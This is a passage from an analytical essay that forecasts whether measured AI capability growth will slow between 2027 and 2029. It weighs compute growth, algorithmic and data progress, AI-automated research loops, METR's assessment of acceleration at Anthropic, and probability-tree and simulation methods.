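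The highest figures, from MIRI, also measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A developer that is catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. But distillation requires a larger model that has already been trained, so it mostly helps developers behind the frontier. The reference question depends on the best score, so 60-fold a year is far too high for this forecast.

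Several sources agree on a low figure for the rate of algorithmic progress, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because their methods measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on LessWrong, lists Epoch AI's early estimate alongside a guess of about fourfold a year by Amodei and an estimate of threefold a year by Gundlach and other colleagues. The last estimate, for instance, comes from the falling price of using open models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

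### Where the gains come from

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI gives two likely explanations, which are that some methods help more as training runs grow and that data has improved.

The main evidence for the first explanation comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an LSTM, an older kind of network. At 10¹⁵ FLOP the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times less. Extending the comparison to 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the Transformer itself and the rule of training on about 20 tokens per parameter.

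Growing compute can look like a series of algorithmic discoveries. Between the two measurements, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.42. If this held at every scale, a developer that kept using the same Transformer but increased its compute fivefold each year would appear to double its algorithmic efficiency annually, measured against an LSTM. If its compute only doubled each year, the apparent gain would be about 1.3-fold a year.

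*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of this research by MIT FutureTech, suggests that growing compute may drive most apparent algorithmic progress. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute the gains mainly to many small improvements that add up. The experiments can't settle this because Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP and had to extrapolate over five powers of ten. They also left out later training stages and took their figure for the effect of better data from other studies.

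Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is data progress. Epoch AI finds much of his case convincing. Developers used to train on raw web text, but now filter it heavily and add synthetic examples of the tasks they want a model to learn. The Phi models, small models trained largely on such data, perform far better than expected for their size. When Epoch AI tried to separate the sources of progress, it also attributed most of it to better use of data, but small changes in the method sometimes reversed the result.

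If Millidge is right, algorithmic progress depends less on the size of training runs and more on money, skilled people and the compute needed to generate examples. That progress could still run into limits. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-time gain, since a developer can remove the bad pages only once (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). They expect data for later training stages to be easier to expand, because developers are only beginning to learn how to build good reinforcement-learning environments.

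### Two cases for slower compute growth

Suppose growth in training compute falls from fivefold to twofold a year at the start of 2027. In powers of ten, it falls from 0.70 to 0.30 a year, while a threefold algorithmic gain adds 0.48. If algorithms are unaffected, effective compute grows at

(0.30 + 0.48) / (0.70 + 0.48) = 66%

of its trend. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, both terms shrink to 43% of their old size, and so does their sum. Over three years, these rates give the 28 and 18 points already calculated for the 2x branch, so only the second case is a slowdown.

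The next table repeats the calculation for higher estimates of algorithmic progress, keeping the ECI trend at 14 points a year. The last column shows the reverse case, where compute keeps growing fivefold but algorithms stop improving.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Compute 2x, algorithms unaffected | Compute 2x, algorithms slow in proportion | Compute 5x, algorithms stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 66% of trend, 28 points | 43%, 18 points | 59%, 25 points |
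| 6x | 73%, 31 points | 43%, 18 points | 47%, 20 points |
| 10x | 77%, 32 points | 43%, 18 points | 41%, 17 points |

If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the disputed efficiency estimate makes no difference. The trend in compute matters more. Epoch AI's 90% interval for recent compute growth is fourfold to sixfold a year. If growth starts at fourfold, a fall to twofold halves the rate, which is exactly the threshold.

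The last column shows that a lack of new ideas could cause a slowdown by itself, but only if algorithms have contributed a lot so far. Even with the tenfold estimate, the yearly gain from algorithms would have to stay below about 1.4-fold for the whole window. Nothing in the recent record suggests such a drop, so a reasonable probability for it is one or two percent.

The truth may lie between the two cases for slower compute. If s is the share of algorithmic progress that moves in proportion to compute, and the rest doesn't respond, effective compute grows at

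(0.30 + 0.48 × (1 − 0.57s)) / 1.18

of its trend, where 0.57 is the proportional fall in compute growth. The result drops below one half when s exceeds about 70%. With the sixfold and tenfold estimates, s would have to exceed 77% and 79%. The forecast therefore depends on whether at least 70% to 80% of algorithmic progress needs growing compute.

### Evidence that algorithms depend on compute

Whitfill and colleagues derive their proportionality result by assuming that experiments limit algorithmic progress. Companies' spending suggests that experiments are at least very important. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

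Small experiments are often a poor substitute for large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of effort. Josephson similarly reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test.

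New ideas also tend to require more and more effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors took increasing amounts of research. To keep algorithmic progress at the same pace, research effort would therefore have to keep growing from another source, such as more staff or AI systems working as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Under that assumption, if effort only doubled each year, efficiency would eventually only double each year too.

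We can roughly estimate s from how companies divide their spending. If a company spends efficiently, the share of its spending that goes to an input reflects how much that input contributes. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, which leaves up to two-thirds for compute. Suppose growth in experimental compute slows from fivefold to twofold a year while the number of researchers keeps doubling. Research effort would then grow at 53% of its old rate, which corresponds to an s of about 82%. The ECI would gain about 20 points, just below the threshold.

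Scale-dependent methods give a lower figure. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, the small-scale gain is 44% of the frontier gain. If only that 44% continued without compute growth, s would be 56% and the ECI would gain about 22 points, just above the threshold. Developers also need experiments to find small-scale improvements, so the two effects can occur together. If they do, s exceeds 90% and the gain falls to about 19 points.

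### Evidence that algorithms can improve without it

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this suggests that algorithms can improve quickly without larger training runs. If the rest of the field could do the same, s would be only about 15%, and the ECI would gain 26 points. But some of the methods behind this progress came from companies with far more compute, which might stop producing them if they had to cut back on experiments.

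Cunningham and colleagues also explain why past scaling may exaggerate the dependence. They first describe an extreme model in which capability is

min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. Capability then equals T², and its growth slows exactly in proportion to compute.

They point out that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected their runs to grow. A company that expects five times more compute next year has little reason to look for methods that work best at today's scale. If compute became scarce, researchers would have reason to look for them, as academic groups with small budgets already do. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues can't rule this out, because they cover a period when compute was always growing.

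This is a good reason to expect some adjustment, but adjusting would take time. Researchers would first have to accept that the shortage was lasting, then find new methods and train models with them. A change in 2027 might help the models of 2029, but the reference question covers all three years.

AI kept improving in 2025 even though the largest training runs barely grew, which also suggests that data and algorithmic progress doesn't depend on the size of those runs. Epoch AI thinks better data is the most likely explanation for the gains. But companies still had more total compute for experiments and for generating data, so 2025 doesn't show what would happen if all of a developer's compute grew more slowly. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

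If growth in all compute fell to twofold a year at the start of 2027, a probability of about 55% for a slowdown in the ECI seems reasonable. This does not account for AI systems that do research themselves. On most of these estimates, experiments matter enough that s is above 70%, but several of the estimated gains are within two points of the threshold. A slowdown would be much less likely if only training compute fell and experiments were protected.

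## Allowing for AI that speeds up its own development

The estimate of a 55% chance of a slowdown if compute growth falls to twofold a year doesn't account for research by AI systems. Developers already use AI to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. Better systems could therefore speed up the development of later ones, and progress might continue at a good pace even if growth in chips and staff slowed.

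### When the loop sustains itself

Because ideas become harder to find, research output has to keep rising just to maintain the pace. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their basic model this requires

a × b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency that each 1% of sustained growth in research output can support. The faster ideas become harder to find, the smaller a is. The parameter b is the proportional rise in research output from one more ECI point, and c is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit of its natural logarithm).

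Cunningham and colleagues set a at 1 because they assume research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5 from the relationship between compute and ECI scores. The loop then sustains itself if b exceeds 1/6.5, meaning each extra ECI point has to raise research output by about 15%.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles while staff and chips stay the same. The ECI then rises by 4.5 points. If a is 1, research output must also double for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last.

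| Gain in research output per ECI point | Research output after 4.5 points | Next doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.5 times as high | takes longer |
| 20% | 2.3 times as high | comes sooner |

The 9% is their rough estimate for recent progress. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which gives the loop about 56% of the strength it needs.

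Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop isn't strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

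The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It would be about 19% with the growth account's 12 ECI points per power of ten of effective compute, instead of the 15 that Cunningham and colleagues use. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, a is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% if c stays at 6.5, so a gain of 9% would already be enough. But with tenfold growth, the 14-point trend implies only about 8 ECI points per power of ten, which lowers c to about 3.6 and puts the threshold at about 13%.

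A loop that can't sustain itself still makes progress faster. If x stands for a × b × c and is below 1, the model implies that the index eventually rises

1 / (1 − x)

times as fast as people and chips alone would make it rise. A loop at half the required strength doubles the pace. But the same formula shows that such a loop gives no protection against a shortage of inputs. If growth in staff and all kinds of compute halves, growth in the index eventually halves as well, unless x increases in the meantime. AI research therefore makes a slowdown less likely mainly if the loop is getting stronger, or if its recent effects haven't fully reached the index yet.

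### How an acceleration can end early

AI may improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose two steps of a training process use equal amounts of compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Total compute falls by about half, and then the gains stop until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A low limit on possible improvement has a similar effect. If a program uses a chip at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, perfect code can only double the program's speed.

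Shortages of experimental compute, training compute or data could also weaken the loop. AI agents may quickly exhaust the easy improvements, which fits METR's finding that agents gained little from larger budgets when they tried to speed up training. Progress could also be narrow, with AI becoming very good at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, but no better at judgment or at learning in unfamiliar settings. Because the ECI favours checkable tasks, it could keep rising even then.

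Their list of evidence against acceleration also includes political and financial limits. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the economy may eventually be too small to pay for ever larger research budgets. But better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to one version of their model but don't estimate its strength, and they expect it to work more slowly than the research loop.

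A separate limit is how long each trip around the loop takes, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on computers that they make faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. This seems highly unlikely to him because training a model or manufacturing a chip will always take some time.

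Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. Ord describes a plausible path that starts with exponential growth at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential. Finally it levels off at a ceiling, possibly far below the limits of intelligence itself. That ceiling might come from the available data, the type of chip, the design of neural networks or flaws in the AI that started the process.

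A steady exponential in effective compute looks like a straight line on the ECI. This path would bend upwards, continue as a steeper line and then flatten. A forecaster who sees the upward bend can't tell how long the steep part will last. Ord points out that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion, since returns may be different beyond that range. Cunningham and colleagues likewise treat their condition as a description of the loop at one moment. For a three-year forecast, whether the faster phase lasts for a year or two matters more than whether growth could ever become infinite.

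### What AI contributes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company's own models made these ratings. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, extends the trend and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. He thinks almost complete automation is plausible before 2028. But the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure its share of progress, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest or the most important.

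OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, when Anthropic compared research decisions by its staff and by Claude Mythos Preview, the model did better in 64% of cases, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. These figures don't directly measure how much faster AI is improving.

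Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up research have been close to, but below, a doubling. In August, it wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The estimate in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 was at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz, and the one in the card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, according to Infobae.

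METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the highest of these estimates. METR's staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They based this judgment partly on a 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate of Anthropic's version of the ECI.

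METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's pace would be 1.2 times the old one without AI's extra help, and that help raises it to 2 times, a factor of about 1.7. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop with 40% of the strength it needs to sustain itself would eventually produce that factor. A doubled pace is therefore compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself, though the loop could be stronger if its effects are still building up.

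The doubling may also be specific to Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Estimates for Anthropic's own models ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on choices made in the analysis.

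Staff estimates are much more extreme. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. In a separate survey, METR (2026) distinguished the speed of work from its value, because people with AI tools often take on tasks they would otherwise have considered not worth doing. For example, an engineer could produce 12 times as many charts without bringing the next model much closer. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

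### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

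Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought explaining the cause of the speedup would give competitors a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is sensible if faster AI development is dangerous. Withholding the explanation also protects a commercial advantage, as he acknowledged.

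The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters most for forecasting a slowdown. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress within 12 months. Outsiders can't examine the reasons, and METR isn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding changed several times during the project. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. The finding deserves some weight because it comes from informed people whom Anthropic did not pay, but it covers only the first of the three years in the reference question.

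METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. METR also said the public August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Developers' published estimates may therefore be too low as well as too high.

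### Naam's case that returns diminish

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to x between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make progress only about 11% to 25% faster than it would be with people and chips alone. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with other technologies, but sees no sign of a sudden explosion.

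Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. However, a shortage of chips might have limited the number of experiments, and AI might have made each experiment more useful. The figures show that token use is a bad measure of research output, but not how much that output rose.

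In a second essay, Naam considers what would happen if developers ran millions of AI researchers in parallel. Researchers whose models predict an intelligence explosion often assume that this would bring large benefits. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments Naam reviews, using more agents solves many problems sooner but does much less to help them solve harder ones. The gains either are roughly logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same small amount, or flatten even faster. Naam shows that logarithmic returns are too weak to sustain the feedback loop if every doubling of software efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research than the last.

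OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in an 88-hour run looks like a counterexample. Naam replies that we can't tell from the number of agents how much the last 9,000 contributed. He concedes that few experiments have tested large teams and that better ways to divide a problem could change the result.

The best response to Naam is that developers replace their models with better ones as well as running more copies. Diminishing returns to the number of agents are weak evidence of how much is gained by making each agent more capable. METR's report, published after his first essay, suggests that this gain is already considerable. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, x would be about 0.4, well above Naam's range.

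The disagreement is smaller for the whole industry. If AI also caused 80% of the 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers, x would be about 0.23, only slightly above the top of Naam's range. This lower figure deserves more weight than the one for Anthropic because the reference question depends on the best released model from any company, although one company pulling ahead would be enough to raise the record.

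The economist Noah Smith, who published both essays on his blog, is undecided about the loop and doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because AI is improving so quickly anyway. But the loop's strength does affect the probability of a slowdown, since only a strong loop could make up for weaker growth in compute.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought better methods after the first stage of training were a more likely cause of such an acceleration than faster growth in physical compute.

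The ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024, so a threefold acceleration would bring it to roughly 24. The present trend of 14 points a year is already 1.75 times the old rate. If the threefold acceleration began by 2027, the index would pass the 21-point threshold within a year, and the reference question would resolve No.

The organisers also asked how the forecasts would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Success on research tasks that take a day would have changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

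These percentages are weak evidence because there were only 18 participants, and some seem to have understood the terms differently. The forecasts also predate the acceleration of 2026, so the same people might give higher numbers today. Still, the results suggest that a forecast for 2027 to 2029 should assign a probability of about 10% to 20% to growth far above the trend.

### Effect on the slowdown forecast

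If METR's 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers is correct, the 14-point average since September 2024 combines about 12 points a year before October 2025 with nearly 17 since. If the forecast starts from 17 points a year, the branch in which compute grows twofold a year and algorithms slow in proportion would gain just over 21 points instead of 18, barely enough to avoid a slowdown. The branch with 1.4-fold compute growth would still stall, gaining about 10 points instead of 9.

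The 17-point figure may be too high, since public models alone don't clearly show an acceleration. AI systems that do research need chips, so a compute shortage would limit how many of them a developer could use. Still, the feedback loop is probably strengthening, and METR found no obstacle likely to stop it within a year. If growth in all compute slowed to a doubling each year from the start of 2027, these considerations would lower the probability of a slowdown from about 55% to about 40%.

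The loop could also contribute less than expected. If AI's help with research is now part of the trend and x is 0.23, losing that help entirely would eventually reduce growth to 77% of its current rate. This would not cause a slowdown by itself, but a smaller fall in compute growth would then be enough to cause one. Allowing for the loop therefore widens the range of plausible outcomes, mostly upwards, because a stronger loop could double or triple the pace, while losing a weak one would reduce it only moderately.

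Acceleration also makes the timing of a stall matter more. In one illustrative case, the index gains 3 points a year from the start of 2027, because other inputs run short and AI never becomes good enough to do most research. In another, the index gains 28 points in 2027 because AI doubles the pace, but then reaches a ceiling and gains 3 points in each of the next two years.

| | Stall before automation | Stall after automation |
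|---|---|---|
| ECI gain in 2027 | 3 points | 28 points |
| ECI gain in 2028 and 2029 | 6 points | 6 points |
| Time horizon at the end, starting from 16 hours | about seven working days | almost 11 working months |
| Answer to the reference question | Yes, a stall | No |

Progress nearly stops in both cases, but only the first is a stall under the reference question. In the second, AI may already be able to do most of the research needed for the next advance, so a new idea or a new supply of chips could restart rapid progress with little human work. A forecaster should therefore give one probability that progress nearly stops before AI can do most AI research, and another that it nearly stops afterwards.

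## Combining the parts into one probability

Compute, algorithms and AI research now each have a forecast, but answering the reference question requires a single probability. A probability tree is the simplest way to get one. The forecaster divides the future into branches, assigns each a probability and a growth rate, and adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in a slowdown.

### A small tree

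The inputs here are illustrative. Over the three years, training compute grows near 5x a year with a probability of 45%, near 2x with 35% and near 1.4x with 20%. Algorithmic progress either slows in proportion to compute or doesn't respond to it at all, with 50% for each. There is also a 30% chance that AI research doubles whatever rate of algorithmic growth would otherwise occur. Growth as a share of the trend is then

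(c + m × a) / 1.18

where c is the growth of compute in powers of ten a year, a is the growth of algorithmic efficiency in the same unit, and m is 2 if AI research doubles that growth and 1 if it doesn't. With compute growth of 2x a year, full dependence and no doubling, c is 0.30 and a is 0.21, which gives the same 43% of the trend, or 18 points, as before.

| Compute per year | Algorithms depend on compute | Probability | Growth without a doubling (70%) | Growth with a doubling (30%) |
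|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | fully | 22.5% | 100%, 42 points | 141%, 59 points |
| 5x | not at all | 22.5% | 100%, 42 points | 141%, 59 points |
| 2x | fully | 17.5% | 43%, 18 points | 61%, 25 points |
| 2x | not at all | 17.5% | 66%, 28 points | 107%, 45 points |
| 1.4x | fully | 10% | 21%, 9 points | 29%, 12 points |
| 1.4x | not at all | 10% | 53%, 22 points | 94%, 39 points |

If compute grows 2x a year and algorithms depend on it, progress slows unless AI research helps. The probability of this slowdown is 17.5% × 70%, or about 12%. If compute grows only 1.4x a year and algorithms depend on it, progress slows whether or not AI research helps, which adds 10%. The total probability of a slowdown is about 22%. Progress stalls only if compute grows 1.4x a year, algorithms depend on it and AI research doesn't help, which has a probability of 7%.

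### Which input matters most

The next table shows how much the answer depends on each probability by changing one at a time from 20% to 80% and holding the others fixed. When the probability of 5x compute growth changes, the two slower branches split the remainder in their original ratio.

| Input | Slowdown if its probability is 20% | Slowdown if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms depend fully on compute | 9% | 36% |
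| Compute grows near 5x | 32% | 8% |
| AI research doubles algorithmic growth | 24% | 14% |

How far algorithms depend on compute has the largest effect on the combined probability, but compute growth comes close. The dependence still deserves the most research, because the available estimates of the dependent share run from about 15% to over 90%, and forecasters won't learn the answer without studying it. They will learn about compute growth anyway as companies order chips and open data centres.

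Treating dependence as all or nothing is also crude. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, uses an adjustable exponent for the effect of research compute on research speed. With an exponent of one half, a developer needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. The tree could similarly include a middle branch in which half of algorithmic growth depends on compute. Compute growth of 2x a year would then give 23 points, just enough to avoid a slowdown, and 1.4x would give 16. If the three cases are equally likely, the chance of a slowdown falls only to just under 20%, but the chance of a stall falls from 7% to below 5%. The stall estimate is more fragile because it comes from a single branch.

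### Why the branches are not independent

The tree multiplies its probabilities as if compute growth were independent of the other two inputs, but they have common causes. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the same investment pays for both chips and researchers, so a shortage of one would probably come with a shortage of the other. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a doubling of algorithmic growth is more likely when compute is plentiful.

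Suppose the chance of a doubling is 50% in the 5x branch, 15% in the 2x branch and 11% in the 1.4x branch. The average is still 30%, but the probability of a slowdown rises from 22% to 25%, that of a stall from 7% to 9%, and that of a 59-point gain from 13.5% to 22.5%. The two inputs now tend to grow fast or slowly together, so small and large gains both become more likely and moderate gains less likely.

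The error from assuming independence grows with the number of events that must happen together. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes progress hitting a wall as growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030, no new type of model arriving, and developers finding nothing else worth spending their resources on. If each of these three had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be under 3%. If slower growth in compute and staff raised the chance of each of the others to 60%, the chance of all three would be about 11%.

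Investment also reacts to results. Weak capability gains disappoint investors, who then pay for fewer chips, which weakens the next gains. Strong gains have the opposite effect. Over ten years this loop could turn a mild slowdown into a stall, but three years leave little time for that. If compute grows 2x in 2027, algorithmic progress depends on compute, and investors respond by cutting compute growth to 1.4x for 2028 and 2029, the ECI still gains about 12 points, which is a severe slowdown but not quite a stall.

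In a small tree, the forecaster can fix this by estimating each probability given the branch already taken. For example, they would estimate how likely AI research is to double algorithmic growth if compute has grown only 1.4x a year, rather than how likely it is overall. This takes a few more judgments, but most people will find the conditional ones easier to make.

### Allowing for errors in the tree

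A calculation gives the probability of an event on the assumption that the calculation itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point for rare catastrophes such as an accident at a particle collider. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

For the reference question, P(X|A) is the tree's 22%. If the tree is wrong, the forecaster can use the 15% prior from base rates. Weighting the two estimates equally gives about 19%.

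A forecaster can choose the weights less arbitrarily by splitting soundness into three parts, as Ord and colleagues do: an adequate theory, an adequate model given that theory, and correct calculations. Here the theory is that effective compute drives the ECI, and the model is the tree with its three inputs. Illustrative probabilities of 85%, 65% and 95% multiply to 52%, which is close to equal weights. The 95% may be too high, since Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, so someone other than the forecaster should recalculate the tree.

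The model gives the lowest figure because the tree has known gaps. It omits the chance that a slowdown comes from a shortage of data (about 3%) or a lack of new ideas (about 1% to 2%). Including these would raise the 22% to about 26%, while using the middle branch for dependence would lower it slightly. A prior based on past cases covers causes nobody has thought to put in a tree, but it leaves out nearly everything known about the chips and power stations of 2028.

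Forecasters who build models make such corrections. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates when AI will automate coding and then AI research. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median for its main forecast was late 2030, but he moved his own to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and for data shortages that the model omits. He had similarly moved the previous model's date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks the later date looks better. His colleague Kokotajlo intuitively expected earlier dates than the new model gave, but mostly went with the model.

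The group also reports that improving its model changed its views more than new evidence did. The improvements moved the median date for fully automated coding by three to five years. A tree drawn up in an afternoon probably has at least as much room for improvement, which is a reason not to give it 80% or 90% of the weight.

The choice of weights hardly matters in this case, since 80% on the tree gives 21% and 20% gives 16%. It would matter more for someone who put 80% on full dependence, because their tree gives 36% and equal weights would bring that down to 25%. A forecaster also needs a prior for a stall. If a third of the slowdowns in the 15% are stalls, that prior is 5%, and equal weights give a 6% chance of a stall.

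The mixture uses the 15% prior from before the expert surveys were counted, not the 20% reached after. The panelists were probably thinking about the same chips, money and data that the tree already covers, so including their answers here would count the same arguments twice. Even the 15% isn't fully independent of the tree, since it rests partly on the history of compute growth. Using the 20% prior would bring the mixture to 21%.

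### What a full simulation adds

A tree limits each input to two or three values. A Monte Carlo simulation instead draws every input at random from a range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that end in a slowdown is the forecast probability.

A simulation helps with results close to a threshold. The tree treats a branch with 22 points as certain to avoid a slowdown and a branch with 18 as certain to be one, although the measured gain could easily differ by a few points. Adding random variation with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the earlier estimate for the difference between two record scores, changes the probability of a slowdown from 22% to 23% and that of a stall from 7% to 6%. These changes are small because the errors on the two sides of the threshold nearly cancel. A simulation can also follow growth year by year, so a fall in compute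 in 2029 would have a smaller effect than one in 2027.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, a well-documented example, forecasts when developers will train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In each run, the model randomly draws growth rates and limits for spending, hardware and algorithms, as well as the amount of compute that transformative AI requires. It then multiplies spending by the computing power a dollar buys and by algorithmic efficiency. Transformative AI arrives in the first year when the product exceeds the required compute. The published results gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The median was 2029, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084.

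Several important inputs came from polls of Epoch AI's staff. The method for estimating the required compute gives an upper limit, so the team used its judgment to scale the distribution by 5/7 towards lower values. The team warned readers not to take the output as its overall view, and noted that models of this kind can exaggerate the chance of very late dates.

The model's most important assumption for a slowdown forecast, and one a reader could easily miss, is that the rate of algorithmic progress doesn't depend on spending. The model draws the two separately, so runs with little investment have the same algorithmic progress, on average, as runs with a lot. This is equivalent to putting no weight on full dependence in the tree, which would make the tree's probability of a slowdown zero, or about 6% with the random variation added. Running the simulation ten thousand times makes the result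 look precise but doesn't test this assumption, because every run repeats it.

The documentation can also differ from the model. Epoch AI writes that spending grows by 146% to 246% a year, but the distribution printed in the appendix implies 34% to 91%, the range that Epoch AI says it replaced in October 2023. A formula meant to cap the gains from specialised hardware at 250-fold takes the larger of two numbers instead of the smaller, so as printed it would give every run at least a 250-fold gain from the start. These may be errors only in the write-up. Epoch AI published its code and a list of corrections, which is more than most forecasters do, but few readers will check them.

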